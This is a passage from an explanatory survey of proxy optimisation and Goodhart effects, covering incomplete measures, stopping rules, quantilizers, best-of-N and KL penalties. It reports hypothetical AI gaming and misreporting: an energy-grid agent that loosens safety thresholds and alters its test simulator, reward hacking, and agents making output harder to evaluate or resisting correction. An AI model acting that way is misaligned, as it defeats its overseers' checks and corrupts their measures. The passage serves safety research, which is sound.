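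Even with better records, a scalar reward can't express every aim. Suppose the designer wants the assistant to maximise the lower of the resident's average company and average rest. The coin toss between X and Y then scores 5, while X and Y each score 0. But under any scalar reward, the expected reward of the coin toss is halfway between the rewards of X and Y, so it can't be higher than both, even if the reward takes account of the whole day.

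Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a scalar Markov reward to express a task with several objectives, and find that it cannot express most such tasks. These limits come from the form of the reward, so they would apply even if the assistant measured company and rest perfectly. An assistant that maximises the lower of the two averages is still seeking as much as it can get, so the results don't show that the resident can have enough of either. Skalse and Abate suggest solving some of these tasks with specially designed learning algorithms instead of looking for a scalar reward that fits.

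## Proofs about maximising an incomplete measure of several goods

Even a measure of the right form may leave out some goods. An agent that maximises such a measure can do harm, because the measured goods and the omitted ones often need the same time, money or attention.

### Four goods and a measure that counts two

Suppose the care-home assistant has 8 hours of staff time a day to divide between company, rest, meals and medical care. The true value of a day is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each. Each extra hour on a good adds less than the one before. The value falls without limit as the hours on any good approach zero, so no amount of company makes up for a day without meals. The assistant's proxy is the sum of the logarithms for company and rest only.

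| Company | Rest | Meals | Medical care | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | −1.9 |

The residents start out short of company and rest, so the assistant helps them at first by moving time to these from meals and medical care. True value peaks at two hours of each good. After that, moving more time does the residents more harm than good, but the proxy keeps rising. Going from 3 to 3.9 hours each of company and rest adds about 0.5 to the proxy and takes about 4.1 off the true value. Two hours of each good is the best plan because it maximises true value, not because two hours is enough, so the example doesn't support Raz.

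Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person's utility rises with every good, a resource constraint limits how much of the goods can exist, and the proxy includes only some of them. The agent keeps changing the world to make the proxy as high as possible. If it settles on a final state, every omitted good ends up at its minimum. If an omitted good were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a good that the proxy includes.

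That need not be a disaster. If true value were the total number of hours, every row of the table would be worth 8 and neglecting meals would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's exact condition for disaster is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When this holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough.

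Diminishing returns, as in the care home, can satisfy the condition. It can also hold when each further gain in one good requires giving up more of the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can total at most 100. A site that starts with scores of 1 for revenue and engagement and 7 for the other two has a utility of 16. If it maximises only revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20 when all four scores are 5, then falls to about 14 when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero.

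The outcome for residents also depends on how far an omitted good can fall. If the care home guaranteed every good at least one hour, the assistant would stop at the third row of the table, where the residents are no worse off than when it started. With a guarantee of an hour and a half, they would end up better off. But a designer has to think of a good to guarantee it, and one who left medical care out of the proxy may forget it again when setting the guarantees.

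Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. An agent that keeps every omitted good at its starting level can safely maximise a proxy that values the remaining goods correctly, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of the omitted goods. Alternatively, a person can keep revising the proxy. In the worst case this fails, because the agent might abolish medical care to gain one minute of company before anyone can react, and the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. But if the agent never wastes resources, a proxy made of the goods that currently matter most will improve true utility over small steps. In the care home, the proxy should count company and rest until each has two hours, and then it has to change. This result supports improving the measure and optimising slowly enough for people to keep correcting it.

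The assumption about waste matters for satisficers too. An assistant that accepts any plan with two hours each of company and rest could choose two hours of everything, or it could give meals and medical care only six minutes each and leave the staff idle.

### Effort on goods that nobody measures

Economists study the same problem in employment. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from the hard-to-measure tasks to the easy-to-measure ones. A school that pays teachers for test scores, for example, may get more test practice and less curiosity. A smaller bonus might then serve the pupils better. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who write contracts, since both have to turn what they want into something they can implement. Unlike a teacher, who may care about curiosity whatever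 the bonus rewards, an agent that optimises only its reward will not care about goods the reward omits.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economic model to AI. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among several kinds of quality, each with diminishing returns, and an evaluator measures only some of them. The agent is motivated partly by the evaluation and partly by the designer's true aims, which it has absorbed to some degree. Only the absorbed aims give it a reason to work on the unmeasured kinds. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts too little effort into these and that the overall result is worse than the best it could have achieved.

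The shortfall may be small. Suppose the four goods in the care home matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the assistant has 8 units of effort. The evaluator gives company and rest their correct weights, and half the assistant's motivation comes from the evaluation. The assistant spends 3.2 units each on company and rest, and 0.8 each on meals and medical care. Total quality is about 5.4, which is 5 per cent below the best possible total of 5.7. With four times as much effort, both totals would double, so in this model a more capable assistant is better for the residents.

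The theorem therefore supports better measures, or training that gets an agent to adopt more of the designer's aims, rather than limits on capability. Wang and Huang suggest, however, that agents above some level of capability might try to make their output harder to evaluate, which could make further capability harmful. They offer this as a conjecture and acknowledge that their analysis of it is incomplete.

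Wang and Huang also claim that an agent's effort becomes more and more distorted as it gains tools. Each pair of tools may create something new to check, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other. If every pair does, ten tools create 55 things to check and a hundred create 5,050. An evaluator that can make five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of them in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. The proof assumes that worse coverage always means more distortion, but this can be false in their own model. With 20 equally important goods and the other assumptions of the care-home example, measuring ten goods lowers the total by about 5 per cent from its best possible value. Measuring two lowers it by only about 3.5 per cent, because fewer measured goods draw effort away from the rest.

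They also propose an index that compares the weight an agent gives each good with its true weight, so that designers can predict problems before deployment. If human raters favour pleasing answers over accurate ones, for instance, the index predicts flattery. The index is less reliable than they claim, because an agent can give a good too much weight and still put too little effort into it if it overweights another good even more.

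A single overall score could take every good into account. Wang and Huang consider this possibility and reply that one score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But the harm comes from leaving some of the goods out, not from using a single score. True value in the care home is also one number, and an assistant that maximised it would choose two hours of each good.

### When to stop optimising

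If moderate optimisation helps and further optimisation harms, a designer could try to stop before the harm begins. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are therefore two directions with an angle between them.

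A walker wants to go north but has a compass that points north-east. In an open field, every step north-east also takes her north. She then reaches a fence that runs 10 degrees south of east. Following it for 100 metres takes her 57 metres further north-east but 17 metres back south. An agent that maximises a proxy may likewise increase the proxy but reduce the true objective when it reaches the limit of what is possible and moves along it.

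Karwowski and colleagues assume that the designer knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Their rule is to stop when progress in the proxy's direction, per unit of distance, falls below the sine of that angle. If the walker knows that her compass is off by at most 45 degrees, her limit is about 0.71. Along the fence her rate of progress is only 0.57, so she should stop there. Any further step would reduce at least one of the possible true rewards within that angle of the proxy. If the rate of progress only falls during training, stopping by this rule also gives the highest guaranteed true reward of any point on the path.

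The rule can be very cautious. East is also 45 degrees from north-east, and if the walker's real destination were to the east, following the fence for 100 metres would bring her 98 metres closer. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. Without it, optimising the proxy harder eventually reduced true reward in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly for situations where avoiding a fall is essential.

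The guarantee depends on the angle the designer sets. If it is too low, the agent may do as much harm as it would without stopping early. Suppose each of four equally important goods comes from a different action. Before the theorem's correction for what the environment allows, a proxy that omits one, two or three of the goods is 30, 45 or 60 degrees from the true reward, respectively. Designers who don't know how many goods they have left out cannot calculate this angle.

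The proof also assumes that a Markov reward can express the designer's real aim. It therefore doesn't cover an assistant that should raise whichever is lower, average company or average rest, because no scalar reward can express that aim.

### How much a safe objective must specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent before it could safely maximise its proxy. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. They count a result as catastrophic if its expected true value falls below a threshold set between the values expected from two robots. The first knows nothing about its environment and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second understands the world thoroughly but maximises an arbitrary reward, so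 it may rearrange the world into something much worse.

Their main theorem shows that a safe proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's preferences. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent can bring it about if it tries, and p is the highest of these chances. D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between two biased coins. One coin's chance of heads is the safety threshold, and the other's is slightly more than the value that an agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary reward. D grows as good outcomes become rarer.

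If these chances are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes in case the agent can't achieve the preferred ones. Their conclusion that a safe objective is practically impossible to specify depends as much on these estimates as on the theorem.

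Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages software for an energy grid and gets a higher reward for fewer outages. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator that tests its code, so the reward rises along with the risk of a severe blackout. A designer could correct the reward once somebody noticed this, but they think there are too many possible failures to rule them all out in advance.

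The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of one another, and that what the designer values is unrelated to what the agent can attain. The first assumption is hard to accept, because somebody who learns that a resident hated Monday in the corridor can guess what she would think of Tuesday there. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but still assumes that the groups' values are independent. Real preferences have more pattern than that, so a safe proxy may need far less information than the theorem implies.

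Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the agent for departing from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation does better than those policies, provided that they are not always equally good. The proof constructs this proxy by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward, then shows that optimising it slightly helps. It doesn't show whether the proxy a designer has will work, how hard to optimise it, or how much the designer would gain. This kind of penalty can also fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a problem covered in the discussion of quantilizers.

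These results support optimising less, which Marklund and colleagues describe as constraining capability. They hope that agents that keep learning people's preferences could be safe without losing as much capability, but they haven't proved it. They claim that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. But developers often train a system and then deploy it with fixed parameters, and such a system may not be explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

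### A limit without a known breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a limit on optimisation for all general-purpose AI. It relies on other people's theorems and proves no new ones. It starts from the premises that a trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because it has limited capacity, finite data and incomplete training, and that the objective never fully captures what the developers want.

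To show that these gaps can be dangerous, they cite theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi about how often extreme errors occur. Suppose the care-home assistant has a million plans to choose from, and their true values differ only moderately. The proxy is nearly right about most of them, but it greatly overrates one plan in 10,000, regardless of how good the plan is. The best-scoring tenth of the plans will be better than average, since few of them are overrated. But the hundred highest-scoring plans will all be overrated, and on average they will be no better than plans picked at random. If the proxy mostly overrates bad plans, such as leaving residents in a corridor, choosing the highest scorers does harm. Optimisation stays useful when extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. The theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions.

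Maier and colleagues think general-purpose systems could plausibly do harm by default, because their errors can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out. They also fear that such systems would resist correction. Because nobody can tell in advance where optimisation starts to do harm, they want developers to limit both optimisation and capability, by stopping training early or restricting the capacity of their models.

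It shows that developers can't rule out harmful errors, but not that such errors are normal. It also gives little help in choosing the limit. Without knowing the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit is below it, or so far below it that most of the benefit is lost. Karwowski and colleagues can say where to stop only because they assume that somebody knows the angle. Stopping early would also add to incomplete training, which is one of the errors that Maier and colleagues complain about, so a gap between a model and its objective is not always a danger.

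### How wrong real measures are

None of these proofs can establish how wrong a real proxy is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fits both a care home where the time spent on meals can fall to six minutes a day and one that guarantees an hour, but maximising the same proxy does great harm in the first and no lasting harm in the second. Someone has to find out which kind a given home is. The angle between two rewards, the rarity of good outcomes and the frequency of extreme errors are also facts about particular systems that a theorem has to assume.

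Researchers can estimate some of these quantities. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements of true reward to estimate the angle, and Wang and Huang suggest comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation to see how much the evaluation affects it. Experiments on language models have also measured how far true performance falls as optimisation continues. All these estimates need an independent standard of true value. If the experts who judge the care home's plans also forget about medical care, they will conclude that the proxy is accurate.

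## Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions

A designer who can't tell how wrong a proxy is can still limit how far an agent departs from behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. Her agent, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that the designer trusts to be fairly safe. One candidate, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is the probability that a person would take each action.

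### The procedure

A quantilizer chooses in three steps:

1. Rank the actions by their expected proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q, a fraction that the designer sets.
3. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

In the care home, the proxy could again be the time somebody else is in the room, scored from 0 to 10. The base distribution is how often the staff choose each kind of day.

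| Plan | Proxy score | Staff | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy corridor all day | 10 | 1% | 5% | 100% |
| Tea party with neighbours | 8 | 9% | 45% | 0% |
| Afternoon visit | 6 | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Television in the lounge | 4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Day alone | 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The corridor and the tea party take 10 of the 20 percentage points. The afternoon visit has 30 points but only 10 remain, so the quantilizer keeps a third of the visit's probability. Dividing the probability kept for each plan by 0.2 gives the percentages in the table. With q = 1, the assistant would imitate the staff. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only the plans the staff might choose.

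MIRI describes this rule as a way of formalising satisficing. But a satisficer's aspiration level is a fixed score, whereas a quantilizer's cut-off depends on what people usually do. This helps answer the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, since a maximiser would usually reach the required level. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if building a maximiser is very rare in its base distribution.

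The ranking still requires an agent with several goods to combine them into a single score. The base distribution can make up for a poor formula, though, if it contains information about balance that the formula leaves out. No weighted sum ranks plan Z, with 4 points each of company and rest, above both of the one-sided plans X and Y. But if the base distribution comes from staff who choose Z 90 per cent of the time and X and Y 5 per cent each, a quantilizer that uses the plain sum with q = 0.5 still picks Z on 80 per cent of days.

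### A limit on expected cost

Write γ(a) for an action's base probability and p(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. If the quantilizer drops the action, p(a) is zero. If it keeps the action, p(a) is γ(a)/q, or less when only part of the action's probability fits. So p(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

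Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.2, the assistant's expected harm is at most five times the staff's. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the costs are, so it covers goods that the designer forgot. It would fail if costs could be negative, because the quantilizer might drop actions whose benefits had offset the harm from others.

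The rule is optimal for a designer who knows nothing about which actions are harmful and requires expected harm to stay within 1/q times the base level, whatever the harms turn out to be. This requirement caps each action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. If the assistant chose the corridor 6 per cent of the time, six times as often as the staff, and only the corridor did harm, the expected harm would be six times the staff's. Within these caps, an agent gets the highest expected proxy score by doing what a quantilizer does, which is to give the top-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then do the same for the next action, until no probability is left. A designer who knows something about the harms can do better, for example by deleting the corridor plan.

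Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's results to guarantees about true value. He treats true value as the sum of the proxy score and a part the proxy omits. If the omitted part is never positive and lowers true value by at most k on average under the base distribution, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q.

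Suppose the corridor is really worth 0 and the other scores are correct. The staff lose 10 hidden points on one day in a hundred, so k is 0.1.

| q | Expected proxy score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.05 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0 |

The best choice here is q = 0.1. Below that, the proxy score keeps rising but the resident spends more days in the corridor. To find the best q, a designer needs to estimate how much harm ordinary behaviour does in ways that the proxy misses. A care home could use its incident records for this, but they cover only the harms that somebody noticed.

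### One disastrous action in ten thousand

A quantilizer makes rare disasters more likely too. Suppose that 1 base action in 10,000 is disastrous and also has the highest proxy score.

| Rule | Chance of disaster in one choice | In 100 independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.01% | 1% |
| q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| q = 0.01 | 1% | 63% |
| q = 0.001 | 10% | almost certain |
| q = 0.0001 | certain | certain |
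| Maximiser | certain | certain |

A 1 per cent risk of disaster on each of a hundred choices gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). People acting normally would have about a 1 per cent chance of disaster over the same hundred choices, so the quantilizer's risk is still less than 100 times theirs. But an assistant that plans each day for thirty residents makes a hundred choices in under four days, so a risk that seems tolerable for one decision may be far too high for a system in constant use.

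### Repeated choices

Repetition causes a worse problem when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose staff make three rounds each evening, and at each round they give a resident a sleeping pill one time in ten. One pill is harmless, but three are dangerous. If the staff decide independently at each round, they give all three pills on one evening in a thousand. An assistant that ranks the pill highest for rest, and quantilizes each round separately with q = 0.1, gives a pill every time. The resident is then a thousand times as likely to get all three pills, although a pill at any one round is only ten times as likely.

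The assistant could instead quantilize the evening as a whole. With q = 0.1, it would give all three pills at most 1 per cent of the time. In practice the risk would probably be much lower, because real staff remember the earlier rounds and almost never give a third pill.

However, planning everything at once makes the optimisation much weaker. Suppose each day's proxy scores follow a bell curve, independently of other days. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that plans a single day averages 2.7 standard deviations above the staff's mean. With the same q, a quantilizer that plans a hundred days together averages only 0.27 standard deviations above the mean on each day.

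Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, studies a version for sequential decisions that allows more optimisation by assuming more about the penalties. The agent moves through a finite set of situations, each with an unknown, non-negative penalty. Penalties add up over time, and later ones count for less. The designer supplies a trusted policy and assumes that its average penalty is small. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case result across all sets of penalties that fit this assumption. In effect, it compares how often it visits each situation with how often the trusted policy does, and maximises expected reward minus a multiple of the largest of these ratios.

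The agent can't just keep a top fraction of situations, because it has to pass through some of them to reach others. Even so, Kosoy proves that a computer can find an exact solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. How well the method works depends on how the situations are described. If the description includes how many pills a resident has had, the agent will treat a third pill as a rare event. Otherwise, no penalty can apply specifically to the third pill.

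### Where a safe base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses quantilizers as a response to Goodhart effects, asks where trusted distributions would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but an agent normally has only a sample of it. If the staff have recorded 500 days, the top 1 per cent is five days, which gives an assistant very little to imitate. A model trained on all 500 can fill the gaps, but it may also give some probability to plans that no member of staff would choose. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make each of these plans a hundred times as likely.

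*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a version that doesn't rely on human behaviour. A robot picks with equal probability from all the states in which it observes a high reward. Some observations are corrupt, such as an inflated reward for standing in the shower. If 200 states show a reward of at least 0.9 and at most 10 of them are corrupt, the robot's expected true reward is at least 0.855, even if the corrupt states are worthless. But this result depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the designer counts every tile in the shower as a separate state, the shower may make up most of the high-reward states. A base distribution built from human behaviour avoids this problem, because splitting an action into a thousand variants also splits its probability among them.

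Another difficulty, which Taylor identified and MIRI mentions briefly, is that ordinary actions may have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose half of the staff's decisions about who sits where at lunch prevent an infection, gaining 100 points, and half cause one, losing 100, so the staff's average is zero. If the proxy scores the harmful seating plans higher, a quantilizer might pick only those and lose 100 points each time. The bound still holds, because it counts the staff's harms and ignores their benefits, but it gives little reassurance.

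Quantilizing also fails when only harmful actions score well on the proxy. If the highest-scoring tenth of the staff's days were all spent in corridors, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose a corridor every day. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes this kind of failure, at extreme scores, from others that can occur at ordinary scores. For example, carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain, even though umbrellas and rain go together. Similarly, if residents have more company on days when the car park is full, an assistant that fills it with staff cars doesn't give them more company, even if it uses ordinary methods.

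### Good plans that people rarely choose

The cap applies to good actions as well. If the staff choose an excellent plan one day in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most one day in ten. It never chooses a plan that the staff never choose, so a quantilizer based on what people already do is unlikely to discover a cure for a disease that nobody has been able to treat.

Lowering q helps only if the good plan ranks above the dangerous ones. In the example with one disaster in 10,000, an excellent action that is equally rare but ranks just below the disaster would have a 1 per cent chance of being chosen at q = 0.01. At q = 0.0001 it would have none, because only the disaster could be chosen. Improving the base distribution is a better remedy. The designer could ask the staff to write down the best days they can think of, or use the plans of an unusually good care home. This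 should make good plans more common but not corridors, though somebody has to check that it does.

### When imitation or full optimisation does better

Carey asks which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the part of true value that the proxy leaves out. Quantilizing does best when this part has an upper limit but no lower one, so actions can be far worse than the proxy indicates but not far better.

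If instead hidden losses have a limit and hidden benefits don't, either full optimisation or imitation has the best guarantee. Suppose a plan can be worth at most 2 points less than its proxy score. A maximiser gets at least 10 − 2 = 8 points from the corridor. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 expects a proxy score of 8.2 but is guaranteed only 6.2, because every plan it keeps might have the full loss while hidden benefits in the plans it drops raise the staff's average.

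If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. For example, watching television might have a hidden value of +900 and the tea party one of −4,000. The staff choose each just often enough for these to cancel out, so the staff's average looks normal. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would hold the tea party on nine days out of ten and lose about 3,600 points a day. This doesn't mean that quantilizers will usually do badly without limits, and in Carey's simulations they beat maximisers even where no guarantee applied.

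It is hard to say which assumption fits a real task. A wrongly filed form can do more harm than a correctly filed one does good, so assuming an upper limit on benefits is reasonable for routine office work. The argument for quantilizing is weaker for an agent with wide responsibilities, because it could cause large hidden benefits as well as large hidden losses.

Carey also warns against the common alternative of choosing the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour. When the actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so choosing one with certainty exceeds every cap and the possible loss has no limit.

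### Best-of-N sampling

Quantilizers seem more practical for language models than GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* suggests. It describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a developer can approximate one with q = 0.01 by drawing 10,000 answers to the same question, scoring them, and picking one at random from the top hundred.

Developers more often use best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is drawn, so its probability of being returned is at most N times its base probability. The same bound on expected harm therefore applies, with N in place of 1/q. With N = 100, the chance of the disaster that makes up 1 in 10,000 base actions is again about 1 per cent.

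A quantilizer gets higher scores on average than best-of-100 under the same cap. With q = 0.01, it always chooses from the top 1 per cent, and its average answer is at the 99.5th percentile. Best-of-100 draws nothing from the top 1 per cent in 37 per cent of cases, and its average answer is at the 99.0th percentile. But it needs only a hundred draws, which is probably why developers prefer it.

Huang (2025) proves in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N can be optimal if the designer picks the right N and the base model gives good answers enough probability. If N is too large, best-of-N leads to reward hacking, where answers score well on the proxy without doing what the designer wants. Huang's alternative treats uncertain scores pessimistically and accepts or rejects each draw at random. Its performance doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows.

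*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses pessimism by lowering the scores of answers that are unlike those the reward model was trained on. It includes a proof that this improves on best-of-N, but only in a deliberately simplified setting with linear models and two-layer networks.

Stronger selection doesn't always end in harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true reward can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

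### KL penalties

Another way to keep an agent near its base distribution is to penalise it for moving away. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train a language model to produce answers that score highly on it. They usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, which is

KL = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/γ(a)).

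For a quantilizer, p(a)/γ(a) equals 1/q for every action it keeps, so its KL divergence is ln(1/q), or about 4.6 for q = 0.01. The divergence is slightly lower if the quantilizer keeps only part of an action's probability. For best-of-N, the usual formula is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100. This formula assumes that no single answer has an appreciable probability. If a model always gives the same answer, for example, the divergence is zero for any N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter bounds for models whose answers have appreciable probabilities.

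The relation doesn't hold in reverse, because an agent can stay within a KL limit of 4.6 and still far exceed the quantilizer's cap on some actions. Suppose a disastrous action normally has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the agent takes it half the time and otherwise behaves normally. Its KL divergence is only about 3.9, but its chance of disaster is 50 per cent, compared with at most 1 per cent for the quantilizer. KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so multiplying a small probability by 5,000 adds little to it.

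For a given KL divergence from the base distribution, the policy with the highest expected proxy score multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An action with an extreme score can therefore become much more likely. Quantilizers and KL-penalised agents are each optimal for their own measure of distance from the base distribution, but the quantilizer's measure is safer if rare actions might be disastrous.

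### How heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL limit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL limit can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that if the proxy scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed, policies can have arbitrarily high average scores while their KL divergence from that distribution is arbitrarily close to zero.

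One can build such a policy by making answers that score above some very high threshold t slightly more common. For example, if the base model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t² for any t of at least 1, its average score is 2. The table compares two policies that make the highest scores more common and otherwise follow the base model.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold t | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
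| Share of answers above t, base model | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Share of answers above t, policy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average proxy score | 22 | 202 |
| KL divergence | 0.08 | 0.0017 |
| Largest p(a)/γ(a) | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Policy B has the higher average score but is closer to the base model in KL divergence. It makes the top answers 100 million times as common, but KL divergence includes only the logarithm of that factor, about 18, multiplied by the 1 in 10,000 chance of giving such an answer. This could not happen with a lighter tail, because high scores would be so rare that the logarithm would grow as fast as t.

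If the extreme scores are errors and true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model has almost the same true value as that model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The word "catastrophic" may mislead, because the policy need not do worse than the base model, though it gains nothing from an enormous proxy score. The danger is greater if some of the rare answers do extreme harm, because true value then also has a heavy tail.

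The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, and true value might increase too. They are more worried about a fixed KL limit. An agent near the limit could raise its score by making its rare errors more extreme, and offset the extra divergence by lowering the quality of its normal answers. They think this is likely but don't prove it.

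A quantilizer's average proxy score is limited, since no answer gets more than 1/q times its base probability, but the true value of its choices can still be disappointing. When scores are continuous, keeping the top fraction q is the same as keeping everything above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the answers above the threshold returns to the base average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q is then no more useful than imitation. If the errors are independent but have a light enough tail, and true value has no upper bound, average true value instead grows without limit.

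The theorems in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also depend on the tail of the errors, but light tails are not enough unless the errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true value follows a standard bell curve. The proxy is exactly right except for mediocre answers (those with a true value between −1 and 1), where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Almost every very high score then belongs to a mediocre answer, and no threshold on the score can raise the average true value above about 1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and distinguishes Goodhart effects by their strength.

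Kwa and colleagues also checked two reward models for heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts written by a language model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They then searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string got 2.2, against an average of 0.3. But the language model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1 per cent of the time would take a KL divergence of about 13 and add only 0.02 to the average score. This suggests that Starling's errors are light-tailed, but it doesn't show that other reward models are safe, and no search can cover every possible text. Kwa and colleagues think the reward hacking people have seen in such models probably comes from errors that depend on true value.

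### Stricter measures of distance

Theorists have recently looked for penalties that respond more strongly to extreme changes in probability. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) discusses one based on the χ² divergence, Σ p(a)²/γ(a) − 1. This divergence squares probabilities instead of taking logarithms, so the more extreme policy now gets the larger penalty, 10,000 for policy B compared with 100 for policy A. The best policy under this penalty increases an answer's probability linearly with its score instead of exponentially.

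*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order α. KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 the divergence is ln(1 + χ²). As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio p(a)/γ(a), which a quantilizer limits. The main result is that for any α above 1, limiting the divergence also limits how far the proxy score can rise, as long as the tail is sub-Weibull, a class that includes some heavy tails but not ones as heavy as 1/t². The quantilizer's cap still works for tails that heavy, because it limits the average of any non-negative score to 1/q times its base average.

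A designer can also remove the heavy tail by capping the proxy. Kwa and colleagues note that this prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce a new error into the proxy. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a stock-trading agent whose rewards are capped in both directions has no incentive to avoid making a loss larger once it passes the limit.

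## Caps, thresholds and target ranges

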